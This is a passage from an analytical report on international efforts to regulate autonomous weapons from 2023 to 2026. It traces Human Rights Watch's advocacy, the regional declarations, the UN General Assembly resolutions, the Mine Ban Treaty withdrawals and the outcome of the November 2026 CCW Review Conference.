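A treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would bind the states that matter least and change little on the battlefield. Few of the Belén signatories were likely to build autonomous weapons, and none of the ten big investors that Docherty and Wareham listed is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in February 2026 that multilateral negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". His warning, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, came after the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign even a voluntary declaration.

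But this argument for staying in the CCW works only if staying would bring those powers into a treaty, and they had given little reason to think it would. The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) reports that Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States had indicated that they could not support negotiating a new treaty in the CCW or through "any other process". If that was still their position, the realistic choice was between a treaty without them and no treaty.

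HRW answered, as Docherty did in Belén, that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even for states that never join. Once most governments have banned a weapon, they can condemn its use as wrong, and even a state outside the treaty faces diplomatic consequences for using it.

The earlier treaties give this some support. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), the landmine treaty mostly ended large-scale use of the weapon outside a few conflict zones, although the United States and Russia had not joined. HRW's strongest figures are on members' conduct. By 2022, members had destroyed more than 55 million landmines and 99 percent of their declared stocks of cluster munitions, and there were no reports of any member using cluster munitions since the cluster munitions treaty was adopted. HRW also wrote that many of the 47 non-members with stocks were phasing cluster munitions out.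 This is consistent with stigma, but armed forces also retire weapons because they are old or unreliable.

The war in Ukraine has tested the landmine ban much harder. At the CCW's November 2023 meeting, several delegations condemned or expressed concern about Russia's use of mines there. Ukraine, a party to the ban, argues that it can "suspend" some of its obligations during the war. The Landmine Monitor, a report that tracks the ban, rejects this argument and cites indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, according to the United Nations.

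Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland's to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania planned to start talks on buying or producing mines after it left, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

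Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) still calls the treaty "effective" and says the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. The scale of the withdrawals supports HRW's view, since five departures from a treaty with 166 members, 28 years after its adoption, are not a collapse, and at least 22 members objected. But all five departing states border Russia, which never joined, and they gave the threat from Russia as their reason. A military power outside the treaty thus both ignored the norm and gave members a reason to drop it. The record suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain its members in peacetime and perhaps some outsiders, but might stop restraining states that expect to fight a non-member.

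Stigma may also be harder to attach to autonomous weapons than to landmines, which are easy to identify. A drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one that an operator guided, so a government accused of breaking the ban could deny it, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

The case for negotiating outside the forum depended heavily on which states would take part. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks that banned them, whereas no nuclear-armed state helped to negotiate the nuclear ban. Participation in talks on autonomous weapons might fall somewhere in between. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". But Article 36 called France's version of this test "fantastical", because every real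 weapon has some human in its chain of command. Supporters of a treaty might therefore have to choose between a ban that capable armed forces would join and one that affects weapons anyone is building. HRW had already chosen the latter, advising supporters not to be "daunted" if users and developers declined to take part.

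## From the General Assembly back to Geneva, September 2023 to November 2026

The next governments to act after the Belén Communiqué came from the same region, although HRW had said the communiqué put pressure on other regions. On 6 September 2023, at the end of a two-day conference in Trinidad and Tobago, members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons. Fifteen Caribbean states endorsed it. Most had probably endorsed the communiqué already, so the declaration added few new supporters, but it was much more specific.

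### The Caribbean and West African texts

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the CARICOM governments wanted a treaty to prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control, prohibit systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate the rest. This is very close to the three-part treaty that Docherty had described in Belén six months earlier, whereas the communiqué asked only for "prohibitions and regulations". The words "or employed" may go further than HRW's ban, because they would cover a weapon built to destroy vehicles if someone used it against people.

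The declaration also matches HRW's concerns in other passages. The governments mentioned policing and border security, and the risk that criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons. They encouraged work "within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums", while the communiqué had named only the CCW and left other venues unspecified. They were less forceful on timing than the governments in Belén, promising to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty.

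Stop Killer Robots was a partner in the conference, which may explain some of the similarity. Agreeing on particular bans was probably also easier for 15 small states than it had been for more than 30 states, including Brazil and Mexico.

In April 2024 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) held its own conference in Sierra Leone and issued a communiqué supporting a binding instrument. This was closer to what HRW had hoped for, since no West African state had signed the Belén text and only Nigeria had sent observers there.

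### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly was one of the two alternatives to the CCW that HRW had proposed in 2022. Austria took the subject there in late 2023 with a draft resolution that 42 other states co-sponsored. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as Resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained. There were fewer votes in favour than in the committee mainly because ten fewer states voted.

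The resolution asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views and report on them by September 2024. It did not start negotiations. It acknowledged both the Costa Rica conference and the summit in The Hague, whose "call to action" Wareham had criticised as too weak, so a government could vote for it without endorsing HRW's preference for the Costa Rica conference.

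The General Assembly passed a second resolution, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) called this a record and described support as "wide and growing". Support was broad and roughly steady. Votes in favour rose between the two resolutions' final votes but fell slightly in the First Committee, from 164 to 161, while abstentions there rose from eight to 13.

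Ukraine abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five states that gave notice the next year that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments that fear a Russian attack seem to have become wary of new limits on weapons generally. Nicaragua, which HRW had listed as a treaty supporter in 2021, also abstained. India moved from opposing to abstaining, and North Korea from abstaining to opposing.

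Resolution 79/62 set up informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member state. HRW wrote that it contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" one. This complicates HRW's case for the General Assembly. Decisions there go to a vote, so no single state could have vetoed a negotiating mandate, and the sponsors might well have won one. They settled for a text that the United States did not vote against, which suggests that sponsors may weaken a resolution to keep a powerful state on board even when it has no veto.

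### How HRW used the communiqué

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a release of 3 January about the first resolution, cited Belén prominently. It quoted the communiqué's call for urgent negotiations and then mentioned the CARICOM declaration, presenting both as evidence that states were reaffirming their support for a treaty. It also cited an October 2023 joint appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC president, for states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

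After that, HRW stopped mentioning the communiqué in its main texts on the subject. Its long submission to the secretary-general in May 2024 does not mention it, although a footnote cites Docherty's speech in Belén. Nor do its releases on the December 2024 vote and the New York consultations, or its statements to the CCW in November 2024 and September 2026. HRW gave no reason, but the most likely one is that it could cite support from a larger group of countries. By May 2025 it counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty, including most of the Belén signatories.

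### HRW and the New York consultations

In its May 2024 submission, HRW rejected the CCW as a forum as firmly as it had in its 2023 statements, saying that the CCW "has run its course" and that negotiating a new instrument there was "impossible". Yet the submission's main precedent for a treaty came from the CCW, whose members agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons pre-emptively. HRW admitted that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon, but the example suggests that the CCW can produce strong rules when no member is determined to stop them.

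Wareham was more restrained at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting*, she said that progress was "falling short" and that discussion did not have to stay within the convention. She welcomed the planned consultations in New York but did not repeat her March 2023 call to move the discussion out of the convention.

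The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a release published the following week, reports that 96 countries sent officials, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW. This was good evidence for HRW's claim that the General Assembly is more inclusive. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the meeting that all UN members should help shape the rules, "regardless of size or technological capability". Several states raised human rights, which the CCW talks had mostly neglected. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke about the right to life, and Costa Rica and Guatemala spoke about who would be legally responsible for unlawful attacks.

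HRW asked states to commit to opening negotiations that year, but they did not. Later in 2025 the UN General Assembly, which HRW had seen as an alternative to the CCW, adopted Resolution 80/57. The resolution calls on the CCW's members to finish the text they were drafting in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations".

### The draft text in Geneva

That work had begun in November 2023, when the CCW's members told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The GGE's Dutch chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, as the talks went on.

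Human Rights Watch called one version of the draft a good basis for negotiations, but said that most of its prohibitions only repeated international humanitarian law. It asked for explicit bans on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It wanted the chair to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. It also asked the CCW's members to adopt a negotiating mandate at their Review Conference in November 2026.

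Support for such a mandate grew quickly in 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 at the start of the March session to over 70 at its end, after a group of African states and others joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the supporters in August. By early September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's 128 parties. These figures are lower than the 120 countries that HRW said wanted a treaty because they include only states ready to negotiate from this text.

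Docherty addressed the GGE's last session on 1 September. She urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", and said that anything less would undo their progress. The provisions she wanted to keep included limits on where, when and against what a weapon can operate, a rule that only a human may change its target or mission, and the ability to switch it off. She still wanted a ban on systems that target people, but said that this and other improvements "can wait for negotiations".

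The GGE adopted a weaker text. Its chair told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to a UN transcript, that it had agreed its report by consensus on 4 September; Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. HRW said that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, which removed:

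- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- references to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- all international law other than international humanitarian law.

Docherty had asked states to keep several of these three days earlier. HRW nevertheless called the result "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

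The cuts matter a lot for the treaty HRW wants. HRW objects to weapons that target people on grounds of ethics and human rights law, and the text no longer refers to either. The cuts also removed predictability, which is part of what HRW means by meaningful human control. Supporters could try to restore all of this during negotiations, but they would need the consent of the states that had just removed it.

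### Why HRW went back to asking for a CCW mandate

In 2023 Wareham told the CCW that it was time to leave the forum, but in 2026 HRW asked the CCW to begin negotiations. HRW does not explain this change in its statements, though they contain some likely reasons.

One reason is that there was now a draft text. In 2023 the GGE had produced little beyond a restatement of existing law, whereas in 2026 Docherty could point to three years of drafting, which she did not want states to waste. HRW also described the majority for negotiations as "the strongest political momentum yet for a CCW treaty process". Timing probably mattered too, because the GGE's mandate ended in 2026 and the Review Conference after November's would normally be five years later.

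HRW could ask for a CCW mandate and still want another forum later, because it had never said that states must stop working in the CCW, and its 2022 report allowed for parallel talks. But its main objection had been to the consensus rule, which had not changed. Under that rule, a proposal backed by a majority of 70 members can be blocked as easily as one backed by a minority of 40. In its September statements, HRW did not explain how supporters would overcome a refusal by Russia or the United States.

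HRW may have thought a mandate was unlikely but worth asking for, since a refusal would strengthen the case for going elsewhere. That would be a reasonable strategy, but HRW did not state it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled at once. Russia objected to observers taking part, notably the European Union, before delegates had adopted the agenda, according to Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026). Talks continued informally, as they had after Russia's similar objections in 2022.

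In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control.

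Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists seven countries that led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year: Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo, acted as a broker, helping the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, draft the mandate and bring the two camps closer together. All four Latin American states had attended the Belén conference.

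Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters during the talks that some countries had power and others had the majority. The delegates argued over a handful of words until after four on Saturday morning, and 15 of them went to a staircase at one point to talk quietly. They finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some states would not accept "negotiate".

News reports differ on who was responsible. The Guardian emphasised Russia's objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. These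 accounts are compatible, because Russia did the most to obstruct the meeting, but a binding mandate would have failed even without Russia since the United States also opposed one.

The new mandate goes a little further than those of 2021 and 2023:

| Date of decision | What the CCW's members agreed to work on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Proposals and possible measures | Ten days in 2022 |
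| November 2023 | Elements of an instrument, of any legal nature | Up to 20 days in 2024 and 2025, then further sessions in 2026 |
| November 2026 | An instrument, with its legal form still open | Two years |

For the first time, the members have agreed to produce an instrument. They will decide its legal form at the end, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's statement in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry said the consensus rule had made it impossible to agree on a binding instrument straight away, although most states wanted one.

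Leaving the legal form until last helps opponents of a treaty, who can bargain for weaker provisions throughout the two years and still refuse to make the result binding. Supporters may then have to choose between a detailed text that is voluntary and a binding one that adds little to existing law. Thöni said the talks should establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead. That keeps the two-tier structure the governments in Belén asked for. But if humanitarian law is the only test for a ban, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people will be hard to include, since soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants.

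Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement and said it showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step but acknowledged that the main work was still to come. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it lacked "a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

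Verity Coyle, HRW's deputy director for arms, called the outcome disappointing and told AFP that it lacked "the urgent action needed to agree new rules" while the technology was "racing ahead", The New Indian Express reports. Her complaint about speed is justified, because Guterres and the ICRC president had asked for a treaty by 2026, and the CCW's members have now given themselves until late 2028 to finish a text that may not be a treaty.

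In the quoted remarks, Coyle did not renew HRW's call to negotiate elsewhere, but Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the same day, said "we must take the issue elsewhere". Reuters also reported that some observers and former military officials wanted states to consider a process outside the CCW.
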